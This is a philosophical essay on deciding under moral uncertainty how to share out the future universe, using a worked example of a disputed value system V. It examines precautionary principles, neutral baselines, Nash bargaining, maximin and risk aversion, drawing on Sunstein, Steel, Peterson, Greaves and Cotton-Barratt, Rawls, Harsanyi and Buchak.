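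The arsenic case shows how this can work. Suppose a version of the principle rules out any policy that might kill 100 people a year. It rules out the old limit, which might kill 112. If the new limit's only danger is its cost, and Keeney's estimate is right, it might kill 28, so this version doesn't rule out its own precaution. If a cheaper limit also kept the possible deaths below 100, efficiency would favour that one.

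For V, the same approach gives an answer that depends on the chosen threshold. If it rules out any option that could yield less than −80, it rules out inclusion, which might yield −100, and recommends exclusion, which can't yield less than −70. V's followers could instead measure harm as the shortfall from the best available choice. Wrongful inclusion then falls short by 120 and wrongful exclusion by 150, so a threshold of 130 rules out only exclusion. Both versions are consistent, and both assume that a point on theory A is worth the same as a point on theory B.

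The allocator could instead adjust the evidence requirement and count a danger only if its probability reaches some minimum, *t*. If *t* is 0.3, both dangers count whenever the credence in theory A is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the principle again condemns both options. Steel similarly argues against defenders of the principle who think a fixed threshold prevents the contradiction, which returns whenever the precaution's own dangers reach that threshold. A version that requires only that a catastrophe be possible, such as the "catastrophe principle" that Neil Manson describes, is even more prone to this contradiction.

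If *t* is above one half, at most one danger can count, but the principle rules out only what the more credible theory rules out. This is close to My Favourite Theory, and it requires a credence. Raising *t* until neither danger counts would violate another of Steel's conditions, that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction.

Efficiency doesn't help much either. Excluding V does no harm and some good on theory A, but it is the most harmful thing the allocator could do on theory B. The allocator can't tell which precaution is less harmful until it knows how much weight to give each theory.

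The tests are more useful when the dangerous part of a value system can be separated from the rest. Most groups would lose little from a ban on torture under either theory, so the ban could pass both tests. The tests are less useful for V because the dispute is over the projects themselves.

Steel also considers several other ways to rescue the principle and finds them inadequate. One, from Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only by the danger that prompted it, so that giving antibiotics before surgery counts as precautionary against infection even if it encourages resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to disregard a plausible and serious side effect. Applied to V, Sandin's approach would let whoever framed the question determine the answer by choosing which danger to start from.

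Other defenders say that a duty not to cause harm is stronger than a duty to provide benefits. Steel replies that regulating is also an act and can cause harm. Whether refusing V a share harms it or merely fails to help it depends on what V would have had otherwise. Stephen Gardiner's "core" version of the precautionary principle applies only where, among other things, a precaution that sacrifices little is sure to prevent catastrophe. It doesn't apply here, because neither including nor excluding V is sure to do that.

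### Rules about evidence and procedure

*Precautionary Principles*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes other readings, on which the principle is a rule about what to believe or how to reach a decision, rather than a rule for selecting an option.

On one such reading, decision-makers should give more weight to evidence of serious harm than to evidence of safety. This is attractive because a false alarm about a safe chemical is usually a smaller mistake than failing to detect a poisonous one. Critics object that this weighting would distort people's beliefs over time, and defenders answer that regulation and ordinary science have different aims.

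The rule doesn't work for V, because any evidence that exclusion is dangerous is also evidence that inclusion is safe. Suppose the allocator starts with a credence of 0.5 in theory A. Expected value favours exclusion if the allocator raises this to 0.6 because it worries about atrocities, and inclusion if it lowers the credence to 0.4 because it worries about losing the great good. If the allocator makes both adjustments, its credence returns to 0.5.

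The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, includes a procedural rule that the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. This seems to support exclusion, because V's followers can't prove theory B, but their opponents are also proposing something and can't prove theory A. As Sunstein notes, everything depends on what the side with the burden has to show.

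The statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the affected parties and examines every alternative, including doing nothing. This is sensible, because it would give V's followers a hearing and might produce a compromise neither side had considered. But it doesn't tell the allocator what to do if the parties still disagree, and the beings with the most at stake may not exist yet to take part.

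### Is the principle incoherent?

All these versions are rather loosely worded, but the philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) claims in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that a more careful version can't do better. He sets out conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet and offers two proofs that no version of the precautionary principle meets them. His objection differs from Sunstein's because he finds a conflict between precaution and other things that people want from a decision rule.

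The first proof concerns a rule on which people should choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose one plan has an 8% chance of killing a thousand people and a 2% chance of killing a million. Another has a 2% chance of killing a thousand and an 8% chance of killing a million. Each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, so under the rule they are equally good. This conflicts with the condition that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. A defender of precaution can drop the demand for indifference, so this proof is a problem only for rules that ignore how bad a catastrophe is.

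The second proof uses a more modest rule and three further conditions:

- **Precaution:** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, choose the other. This applies only if the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** If the ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe makes up for it exactly. (Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.)
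- **Dominance:** Don't prefer one option to another that turns out at least as well in every possible situation.
- **Ordering:** People can rank all the options, and their rankings don't go in circles.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Thomas Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the trade-off condition with a gamble adapted from Steel. The possible results are +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a probability of 25%. A second gamble lowers the probabilities of +10 and −10 to 15% each and raises the other two to 35%. The smaller chance of the best result offsets the smaller chance of the worst, and both gambles are worth 0 on average. If −10 is a catastrophe and ten percentage points is a large enough difference, precaution favours the second gamble, but the trade-off condition treats the two as equally good.

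Peterson responds by giving up precaution as a guide to action. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he keeps it as a guide to belief, which includes the ideas that we should prefer false alarms to missed dangers and must consider all expert views.

Boyer-Kassem gives up the trade-off condition instead. He argues that precaution rests on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, and the condition contradicts this. He also doubts that deaths and economic gains can be measured on a common scale. Another objection is that Peterson's conditions require a list of possible outcomes, but some of the worst environmental harms, such as the damage refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer, came as a surprise.

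He also thinks Peterson has misdescribed precaution. Suppose a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant has two possible methods. The first kills the team in one scenario, which has a probability of 10%. The second kills it in any of six scenarios, each with a probability of about 5%, so the total risk is about 30%. Peterson's rule compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each method, so it picks the second, which no cautious person would choose. After Peterson replied to these criticisms, Boyer-Kassem stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

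Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that much of this defence doesn't remove the conflict. He drops dominance and ordering. People need only say which options are acceptable, not which of two outcomes is better or which of two events is more likely.

He also weakens the trade-off condition to say only that choosing an option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is acceptable in at least one case. A patient makes such a choice when they accept a noticeably more dangerous operation in the hope of a fuller recovery. Even the weaker condition contradicts precaution, which always rules out such choices.

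Stewart's version of precaution counts every scenario that leads to the catastrophe, so the repair-team example as told here doesn't affect it. He isn't persuaded by the point about unknown outcomes, because he doubts the principle has any interesting use unless people can describe the outcomes at least roughly.

Stewart's proof reaches a contradiction almost immediately, because one condition contains "never" and the other "at least once". The proof can't show which condition to abandon, but it shows how much Boyer-Kassem has to reject if he keeps this form of precaution. Denying that deaths and money share a scale isn't enough. He would also have to say that nobody may ever accept a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe for any benefit.

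Stewart's form of precaution can at least avoid paralysis over V. It applies even if the two catastrophes can't be compared, as may happen when they belong to different moral theories. It rules out inclusion if theory A is sufficiently more likely than theory B, and exclusion if theory B is sufficiently more likely, which is again close to following the more credible theory. If the allocator can't say which theory is more likely, the rule gives no advice.

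### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart then considers a rule that uses trade-offs and precaution at different stages. It suits an allocator that can't settle on one credence but can set a range. The allocator first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one credence in the range. From these, it chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

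Suppose the allocator's credence in theory A lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Inclusion has the highest expected value if the credence is below 5/9, and exclusion does if it is above 5/9, so both survive the first stage. The lowest expected value in this range is −46 for inclusion and −34 for exclusion, so the rule selects exclusion. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, the lowest values are −28 for inclusion and −43 for exclusion, so the rule selects inclusion. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8, only exclusion survives the first stage, so the precautionary step isn't needed.

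The answer changes if V can receive a partial share of the resources. At a credence of 5/9, every share has an expected value of −20, so they all pass the first stage whenever the range includes 5/9. A share of one third is worth −20 at every credence, while any other share could be worth less. The rule therefore gives V one third of the resources for both of the wider ranges, and the allocator doesn't have to decide exactly how credible theory A is.

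This advice is definite but fragile. The one-third share passes the first stage only because of a tie at 5/9. If dividing the resources made them even slightly less valuable according to both theories, the tie would disappear and the choice would again be between full inclusion and exclusion. The tie and the one-third figure also depend on a point being worth the same on theory A as on theory B.

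Paul Bartha and his co-authors would first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value. If the only options are to include a value system fully or exclude it, either could end in catastrophe, so we can choose between them at the first step only by comparing how likely or how bad the catastrophes are.

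## What is the neutral starting point when the whole future is to be shared out?

Precautionary rules tell people to prevent harm, and a harm is a change for the worse relative to some baseline. In environmental law, the baseline is usually the world without the new activity, so a company that wants to release a chemical into a clean river has to justify doing so, but no one needs a justification for leaving the river as it is. If the allocator had a baseline like this, it could ask anyone who wanted to depart from it to make the case, and the strong precautionary principle might no longer forbid every option.

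Even the environmental baseline is sometimes unclear. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, considers microbes that could clean up oil spills and nuclear waste. The microbes might escape and do damage, but without them people have to live with the pollution. Stone also points out that damage to the high seas or the seabed is hard to remedy in law, partly because nobody owns these areas.

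Distant galaxies are an extreme case of the same difficulty. Nobody uses them or depends on them. If V's followers get none, one observer can say the allocator took away their share, and another can say it declined to give them a gift. No earlier state of affairs shows which description is right.

### Status quo neutrality

The simplest baseline is whatever people have now. Sunstein, in *The Partial Constitution* (1993), argues that American constitutional law has often treated this baseline as neutral when it isn't, a mistake he calls status quo neutrality. *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett's 1994 review of the book, quotes his definition. People make the mistake when they start from existing property, income, legal entitlements and preferences, so that "respect for the status quo signals neutrality" and any departure looks partisan. Sunstein objects that the legal system created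 ownership rights, so a government that leaves them alone is making a choice that needs a reason as much as any reform does.

Sunstein's earlier article, *Lochner's Legacy*, applies this to the US Supreme Court, which struck down laws on minimum wages and maximum hours between 1905 and 1937. According to the article, the judges thought of the common law as part of nature, so they saw a minimum wage as interference and doing nothing as neutral. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, examines whether judges of the time thought this way. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, grants that his article "was not a work of legal history", but finds Bernstein's picture incomplete. The point about baselines doesn't depend on what the judges thought. If the baseline is the market wage, a minimum wage takes money from employers, but if it is a living wage, a low wage takes money from workers.

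Bennett complains that Sunstein never explains what makes a reason good enough. He also points out that Sunstein defends the holdings he claims to distrust, because secure property lets people plan and gives them some independence from the state. The first complaint is fair. But Sunstein's defence of property is useful to an allocator, because it covers farms and savings and doesn't obviously cover galaxies that nobody has reached. V's followers and their opponents may both have a strong claim to keep what they own today, without this giving either group a greater claim to the rest of the universe.

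### Whose values each starting point favours

Dividing space according to present power would extend status quo neutrality beyond Earth. It would favour the values of whichever countries and companies are strongest at the time, and Forethought suggests those values may owe much to luck. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. This division would also leave out beings that can't exercise power. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do, and future engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

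An equal split, which sounds fairer, requires deciding who gets the equal shares. Equal shares per person favor value systems with many followers, while equal shares per value system let a group gain by splitting into two sects. Suppose that V has one rival, so its equal share is a half. If the rival splits into nine groups, V's share falls to a tenth. The value of V's share then changes from −40 to +8 on A and from +5 to −55 on B, although nobody has changed their mind about V. Equal amounts of space also aren't equally useful to every group. A group that wants one pleasant galaxy needs very little, while a total utilitarian may value each further galaxy as much as the last.

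Leaving space unsettled is the closest match to the environmental baseline, since it is the world without the new activity. Some environmentalists want exactly that. People who care most about preventing suffering might also accept it, because empty galaxies contain none. Total utilitarians would see it as the loss of nearly all the value the future could hold. On theory B, it is presumably about as bad as excluding V.

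Postponement would give people time to work out what is right, but it still takes sides, because it favours groups that expect to win arguments over groups that fear their children will drift away from tradition. Forethought expects advanced AI to make reflection much easier, with each person able to run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. But reflection can drive people's views apart, and differently trained AI advisers could widen the gap. Much would depend on who governed in the meantime and who trained the advisers. A better reason to postpone than neutrality is that the allocator can still change its mind afterwards.

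A lottery could pick one group to decide everything. Someone would have to choose the entrants and set the odds, which raises the same questions as equal shares. Lotteries also suit people who care only about expected value. On either side's theory, a fair draw between V's followers and their opponents has the same expected value as an equal split, but it has a 50% chance of letting V's projects take up everything. Opinions about such gambles differ sharply. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. A lottery with matching odds would give the man a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

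The remaining candidate is open conflict, which might be what happens if nobody agrees. It is realistic, because a group is unlikely to accept a settlement that it expects to be worse than fighting. But it favours groups that fight well and groups that mind destruction least, and fanatics may have both advantages.

### Bargaining from a breakdown

In bargaining theory, the outcome depends on the starting point, called the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if talks fail. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over this point. If one agreement gives two parties gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 6, both total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the Nash solution is the even division.

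Kaczmarek and colleagues list four conditions that only this solution meets:

- Measuring a party's gains in different units doesn't change the result.
- No other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Parties with the same valuations and the same disagreement outcome do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result.

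Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution to a single agent's moral uncertainty. The parties are the moral theories in which the agent has some credence, each with an imagined representative who bargains for it. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that theory before multiplying the gains together, so more credible theories have more influence.

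This approach doesn't require a common scale, because multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same option still has the highest product. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence doesn't change the result either, so the approach avoids one of the main objections to My Favourite Theory.

When real groups negotiate, the disagreement point is a question of fact, if a difficult one. Moral theories don't literally negotiate, so nothing in particular would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and they discuss several options:

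- **Anti-utopia:** each theory gets the worst available outcome by its own standards, even if no single option is the worst for every theory.
- **Random dictator:** a lottery picks a theory, with odds equal to the credences, and that theory's favourite option goes ahead.
- **An outside standard:** for example, the agent does nothing, or does whatever is best apart from moral considerations.

They find none of these uniquely compelling. "Doing nothing" is an especially poor guide for the allocator, because it could mean leaving space empty or letting the first arrivals keep what they reach.

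### What V gets

Suppose that theories A and B have equal weight. If a breakdown is worth *a* on theory A and *b* on theory B, the Nash solution is the share *s* that maximises

(20 − 120*s* − *a*) × (−70 + 150*s* − *b*)

provided that neither side does worse than it would in a breakdown. A's representative will accept a share of up to (20 − *a*)/120, and B's representative will insist on at least (*b* + 70)/150. The product is largest halfway between these two limits. If the halfway point is above 1, V gets everything.

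| Disagreement point | Worth on theory A | Worth on theory B | V's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V is excluded | +20 | −70 | Nothing |
| Space stays empty | 0 | −70 | One twelfth |
| Conflict, worse for B | −100 | −145 | One quarter |
| Fair lottery | −40 | +5 | One half |
| Anti-utopia | −100 | −70 | One half |
| Conflict, worse for A | −160 | −70 | Three quarters |
| V is fully included | −100 | +80 | Everything |

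The values for empty space and for the conflicts are invented, like the rest of the example. Starting from empty space gives V so little because A's representative has at most 20 to gain from settlement and can easily refuse a deal, while B's has much more at stake.

If the disagreement point is itself a possible division, bargaining ends there, because any change in V's share helps one side at the other's expense. This would matter less if someone found a real compromise, such as a modified version of V's projects worth +10 on A and +60 on B. Starting from the fair lottery, the representatives would gain 50 and 55, and the compromise would be the Nash solution. But an extreme starting point can block this agreement, even though it looks excellent from most others. A's representative would reject it starting from exclusion, because 10 is less than 20, and B's would reject it starting from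 full inclusion, because 60 is less than 80.

The conflict rows show how V's followers can gain from threats. They get three quarters if they can make a breakdown worth −160 on theory A, perhaps by committing atrocities in war worse than anything they would do with a share. At −220, they get everything. Weighting by credence only partly prevents this. Even if the allocator's credence in theory B is just 1%, V still gets everything when a breakdown is worth −12,000 on A and −70 on B. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a very improbable theory can prevail whenever a breakdown is bad enough according to its more credible rival.

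They also have two objections to the approach itself. One is that it treats giving V half a share as just as good as tossing a fair coin to decide whether V gets everything, but most people who want to split a sum between two causes wouldn't be just as happy to toss a coin for it.

Their other objection is that the answer can depend on how many decisions one considers together. Jenny is torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund work on extinction risk or help for local homeless people. Under the approach, she should toss a coin for each choice if she takes them separately, but if she takes them together, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk, so that each theory prevails on the issue that is more important by its standards. An allocator could likewise get different answers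 depending on whether it divides the galaxies and writes their laws at the same time.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that agents should consider all the plans they can decide on now, which for Jenny means all four combinations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value. In the later published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

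### What would make a baseline neutral?

No baseline can be neutral in its effect on V's share. Any increase in that share is good if theory B is true and bad if theory A is true, so one side could always have done better from a different baseline. A baseline might still be neutral in a weaker sense, if it applied the same rule to both sides and didn't depend on who was powerful, how people counted the groups or what anyone threatened to do.

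Anti-utopia, which starts each theory from its own worst outcome and doesn't depend on military strength, comes closest to a neutral starting point. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that adding an option nobody wants can change it. In their example, a grant-maker choosing between good causes receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. The proposal is worth −50 on a theory on which the rats matter and 0 on one on which they don't. It shouldn't affect the choice between the other causes, but it would make anti-utopia much worse on the first theory.

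V's followers could exploit this by proposing a plan worth −160 on theory A and −70 on theory B. Nobody has a reason to choose this plan, because exclusion is far better on A and no worse on B, but adding it would raise V's share from a half to three quarters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose ignoring any option that is worse than another on one theory and no better on the rest, which rules out this plan.

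Even with this repair, anti-utopia is neutral only between the theories someone has admitted to the bargaining, and someone also has to set their weights. Equal weights would give V half of everything even if theory B had one chance in a million of being true. Weighting by credence avoids this, and in the running example gives V a share equal to the credence in theory B. But then the allocator has to estimate that credence, which a neutral starting point was supposed to make unnecessary.

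### Fairness instead of neutrality

A baseline may not need to be neutral if there is a good reason for it. Kaczmarek and colleagues take this approach by starting each theory with what they consider its fair share of the agent's resources, much as owners in a market start with their own property and trade only if they want to. Sunstein also accepts the status quo where independent reasons support it. For the allocator, someone might argue that nobody made the galaxies, so everyone has an equal claim to them, or that a treaty conference open to all would have the authority to set the starting point.

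This is more promising than looking for a baseline with no moral content, but it means the allocator has to settle part of the moral dispute before it can start being cautious. Total utilitarians, for example, don't think equal shares matter in themselves, so they would need some other reason to accept them. Bennett makes a related point about Sunstein's appeal to reason. If reasoning always led to a single answer, we would end up in the same place whether we started from private property or from a common pool. The starting point matters most when the arguments don't settle the question, and then it is hard to find a further argument for one starting point over another.

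Legitimacy may help more, because people often accept results they dislike when they consider the procedure fair, as losing candidates do after most elections. A fair procedure could settle who gets a galaxy when the claimants only want different things, but it is less persuasive when one side believes the winner will commit atrocities there. The beings affected may never have agreed to the procedure, whether they are V's victims (if theory A is true) or those who would have enjoyed the great good (if theory B is true).

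## When is it rational to choose by the worst case?

An allocator that can't find a neutral starting point for counting changes could compare final outcomes instead. One way to do this is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the allocator would exclude V, because the worst outcome of excluding it is −70 and the worst outcome of including it is −100. If partial shares are possible, the allocator would give V a third of the resources, because the worst outcome is then −20 and every other share has a worse one.

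Neither answer depends on how credible the theories are. That is maximin's main attraction, but following it can mean giving up a lot of expected value. If the allocator is 99% sure of theory A, excluding V has an expected value of 19.1, which is 39.1 points better than the one-third share. If it is 99% sure of theory B, full inclusion is 98.2 points better.

Maximin also compares plans only by their worst outcomes. Suppose one plan is worth −19 whichever theory is true, and another is worth −20 if theory A is true and +60 if theory B is true. Maximin selects the first plan, which is one point better if A is true but 79 points worse if B is true.

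### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls, maximin's best-known defender, didn't think it suited every decision. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would judge each set of rules by how it treated whoever ended up worst off. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls found this kind of reasoning plausible:

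- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Otherwise he considered it only "a rule of thumb" for special circumstances.

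Stephen Gardiner based his core precautionary principle on the same conditions. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, and doesn't much care about the extra $50, should choose B. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. Otherwise, people could block almost anything by imagining a disaster it might cause.

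Gardiner thinks climate change fits the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees about the cost. He argues that doing everything possible to prevent the worst case would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty, so he finds it implausible that governments should care little about what they would give up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single rule of this kind matches people's intuitions about precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation do better together.

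### Applying the conditions to V

The allocator nearly meets the condition about probabilities, but it probably isn't completely ignorant. It might be able to place its credence in theory A between 0.2 and 0.8, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Bounds of 1% and 99% are almost as uninformative as having no probabilities, while bounds of 1.99% and 2% amount to an ordinary risk.

Gardiner's realism requirement is hard to combine with this condition. To call an outcome unrealistic is already to judge its probability, so the allocator has to know enough to dismiss far-fetched dangers but not enough to estimate the others. It is also unclear what would make a moral theory realistic. Physics can help determine whether an ice sheet might collapse, but not whether V's projects are the great good. An allocator that dismisses either theory as unrealistic has effectively decided about V before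 applying maximin. If it dismisses theory B, exclusion is certain to be worth +20 and maximin excludes V. If it dismisses theory A, maximin includes V.

The options that maximin rejects have outcomes one could hardly accept, since including V might fund atrocities, but so does the option it chooses. Rawls's conditions describe someone who can fall back on a tolerable minimum, such as Gardiner's slap on the wrist. Suppose that option B instead brought either $50 or death by drowning. If drowning were slightly better than being shot, maximin would still recommend B, but avoiding being shot would no longer be a good reason to give up the chance of an extra $50.

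The choice about V is more like this second version. The worst outcome of exclusion is losing the great good, at −70. The worst outcome of the one-third share is −20, but this may be intolerable too, because the share still allows some atrocities if theory A is true.

That makes it hard to meet the condition about gains. If −70 is a catastrophe, the allocator can't be nearly indifferent between −70 and something much better. Even with the one-third share, the allocator would have to care little about the difference between −20 and +80 on theory B. This might be reasonable for a group whose aims need few resources, but for total utilitarians, further gains may matter at every level.

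### Could the allocator create a floor?

A defender of maximin can reply that the groups could create a tolerable minimum themselves. The groups might agree to ban deliberate torture everywhere and to guarantee each group a modest share of resources. People with ordinary views about the good life might then be sure of getting most of what they want.

Maximin chooses the compromise from the bargaining example, worth +10 on theory A and +60 on theory B, because its worst outcome is +10, while the options it replaces could be worth −100 or −70. The compromise is only 10 points worse than the best option if A is true and 20 points worse if B is true, so the case fits Rawls's conditions for using maximin well. Expected value also favours the compromise if the credence in theory A is between about 0.15 and 0.93, so the allocator needs only a rough estimate of that credence.

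Such a compromise may not exist. If V's followers want exactly what is wrong under theory A, a version of their projects that is acceptable under A may be worth almost nothing under theory B. A modest guaranteed share wouldn't help a total utilitarian much either, because one galaxy out of billions is close to nothing. And a ban on torture limits how bad the outcome can be only if someone can enforce it. If enforcement might fail under every option, the worst cases could all be equally bad, and maximin would give no reason to choose one option over another.

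### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

The economist Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin leads to absurd choices even in ordinary life. He imagines a New Yorker who is offered both a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there at once, and the plane might crash.

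The worst outcome of the New York job is being stuck in a poor job, and that of the Chicago job is death in a crash. Maximin therefore recommends New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi thinks the basic fault is that maximin lets a disaster determine the decision, however improbable the disaster is. For example, if the allocator has to either include V fully or exclude it, maximin excludes V even if theory A has only one chance in a million of being true.

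This example doesn't meet two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, because accident records show how likely a crash is and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. It refutes maximin as a universal rule, but Rawls never claimed it was one.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but says this happens only when those choices come close to maximising expected utility. When the two rules lead to very different policies, he thinks maximising expected utility is always better.

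The running example partly supports him. When the credence in theory A is between 1/2 and 2/3, the best available expected value is within 10 points of the one-third share's −20, so an allocator that knew its credence was in this range would lose little by following maximin. It would lose a lot if it were nearly certain of either theory.

Economists also object that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein describes a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second. Sunstein replies that the example gives probabilities, whereas the defence of maximin concerns Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.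 Someone can use maximin under that kind of uncertainty without being committed to using it when probabilities are available.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, for example, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, if the allocator maximises expected value and excludes V, an observer can infer that its credence in theory A is at least 5/9. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but this wouldn't show that the dogs had good evidence for them. He also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could assign a probability to Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but asks whether anyone would contemplate acting on it.

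Sunstein's answer is convincing, because choosing an option doesn't create evidence about what will happen. But a lack of probabilities isn't a reason to expect the worst. Suppose an urn contains blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and you win $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and lose $1,000 for a green one. You have no more reason to expect green than blue.

You might respond by treating the two colours as equally likely, following what philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. For V, the answer would depend on how the allocator divides up the theories, as it can under My Favourite Theory. Equal credence in A and B favours inclusion, but if the allocator counts A as two theories, those two together get 2/3 of the credence, which favours exclusion.

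### Two reasons for pessimism

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two possible reasons for giving worst cases extra weight: aversion to ambiguity and avoidance of risk. People who are averse to ambiguity act as if the probabilities are unfavourable when they can't determine them precisely. People who avoid risk give worse outcomes more weight even when they know the probabilities.

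Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving*, describes a common model of attitudes to ambiguity. The chooser considers a range of probabilities, calculates each option's expected value across that range, and scores the option by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values. An ambiguity-averse chooser gives the highest value a weight below 1/2.

Suppose again that the allocator's credence in theory A is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected value of including V ranges from −46 to +8, and the expected value of excluding it ranges from −34 to −7.

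| Weight on the highest expected value | Include V | Exclude V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −46 | −34 |
| 1/4 | −32.5 | −27.25 |
| 1/2 | −19 | −20.5 |

An allocator that gives both ends of the range equal weight includes V, and one that gives the highest expected value a weight below 4/9 excludes it. Maximin is the most extreme version of this model. If the credence could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected values are the worst outcomes, −100 and −70, and an allocator that gives weight only to those is using maximin.

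Risk avoidance doesn't require a range of credences. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. For example, a chooser might square the probability, so a 50% chance of doing better counts as only 25%.

Buchak illustrates this with a choice between law school and music school. A successful legal career is worth 1, a successful musical career is worth 10, and failing at either is worth 0. The chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music. Expected value favours music, by 1 to 0.99, but squaring the probabilities favours law, by about 0.98 to 0.1. She thinks either choice is reasonable, but choosing law would be too cautious if the chance of success in music were 98%.

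For V, suppose the credence in theory A is 0.5:

- Include V: −100 + 0.25 × 180 = −55
- Exclude V: −70 + 0.25 × 90 = −47.5

The risk-avoidant allocator excludes V, although including it has the higher expected value. It excludes V whenever credence in theory A is above about 0.47, while an allocator that maximises expected value does so only above 0.56.

If partial shares are possible, the same allocator gives V one third of the resources at any credence between 1/3 and about 0.75. It includes V fully below that range and gives it nothing above. The allocator therefore makes the same choice as maximin within the range, but not when one theory is much more credible than the other. It also avoids Harsanyi's objection, because squaring the probabilities makes a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash count as about two in a billion, which is still far too little to justify staying in New York.

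Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for worst-case reasoning, and it seems closer to what worries people about V. If the allocator learned that its evidence supported a credence of exactly 0.5, no ambiguity would remain, but anyone who feared atrocities would still fear them.

Buchak also proposes that when you choose for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, you should assume that they give as much weight to worse outcomes as a reasonable person could. She applies this to climate policy, which affects future people whose attitudes nobody knows. She adds that attitudes to risk make the most difference when a choice happens only once and its possible outcomes are very different. (Over a long series of similar gambles, good and bad luck tend to cancel out.) These conditions all hold for dividing up the universe, so the allocator has a good reason to be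 more cautious than expected value requires.

This kind of caution still requires a credence in theory A, so it can't solve the problem that made maximin attractive. Buchak's principle also requires us to know which outcomes are worse. The beings affected by V's projects might agree about how much risk to take and still disagree about whether those projects are atrocities.

### What maximin gives up

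Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it will probably make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same choice, either because a very bad outcome is fairly likely or because an unlikely outcome is bad enough to matter anyway. In another, very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and the last is Knightian uncertainty.

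Even under Knightian uncertainty, he thinks people should consider how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what they would lose by avoiding the worse one. Suppose a new technology could produce $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, with no known probabilities. Under maximin, a country would ban it. But a $10 million loss may not matter much to a whole country, and with a ban it would lose the chance at a far larger gain.

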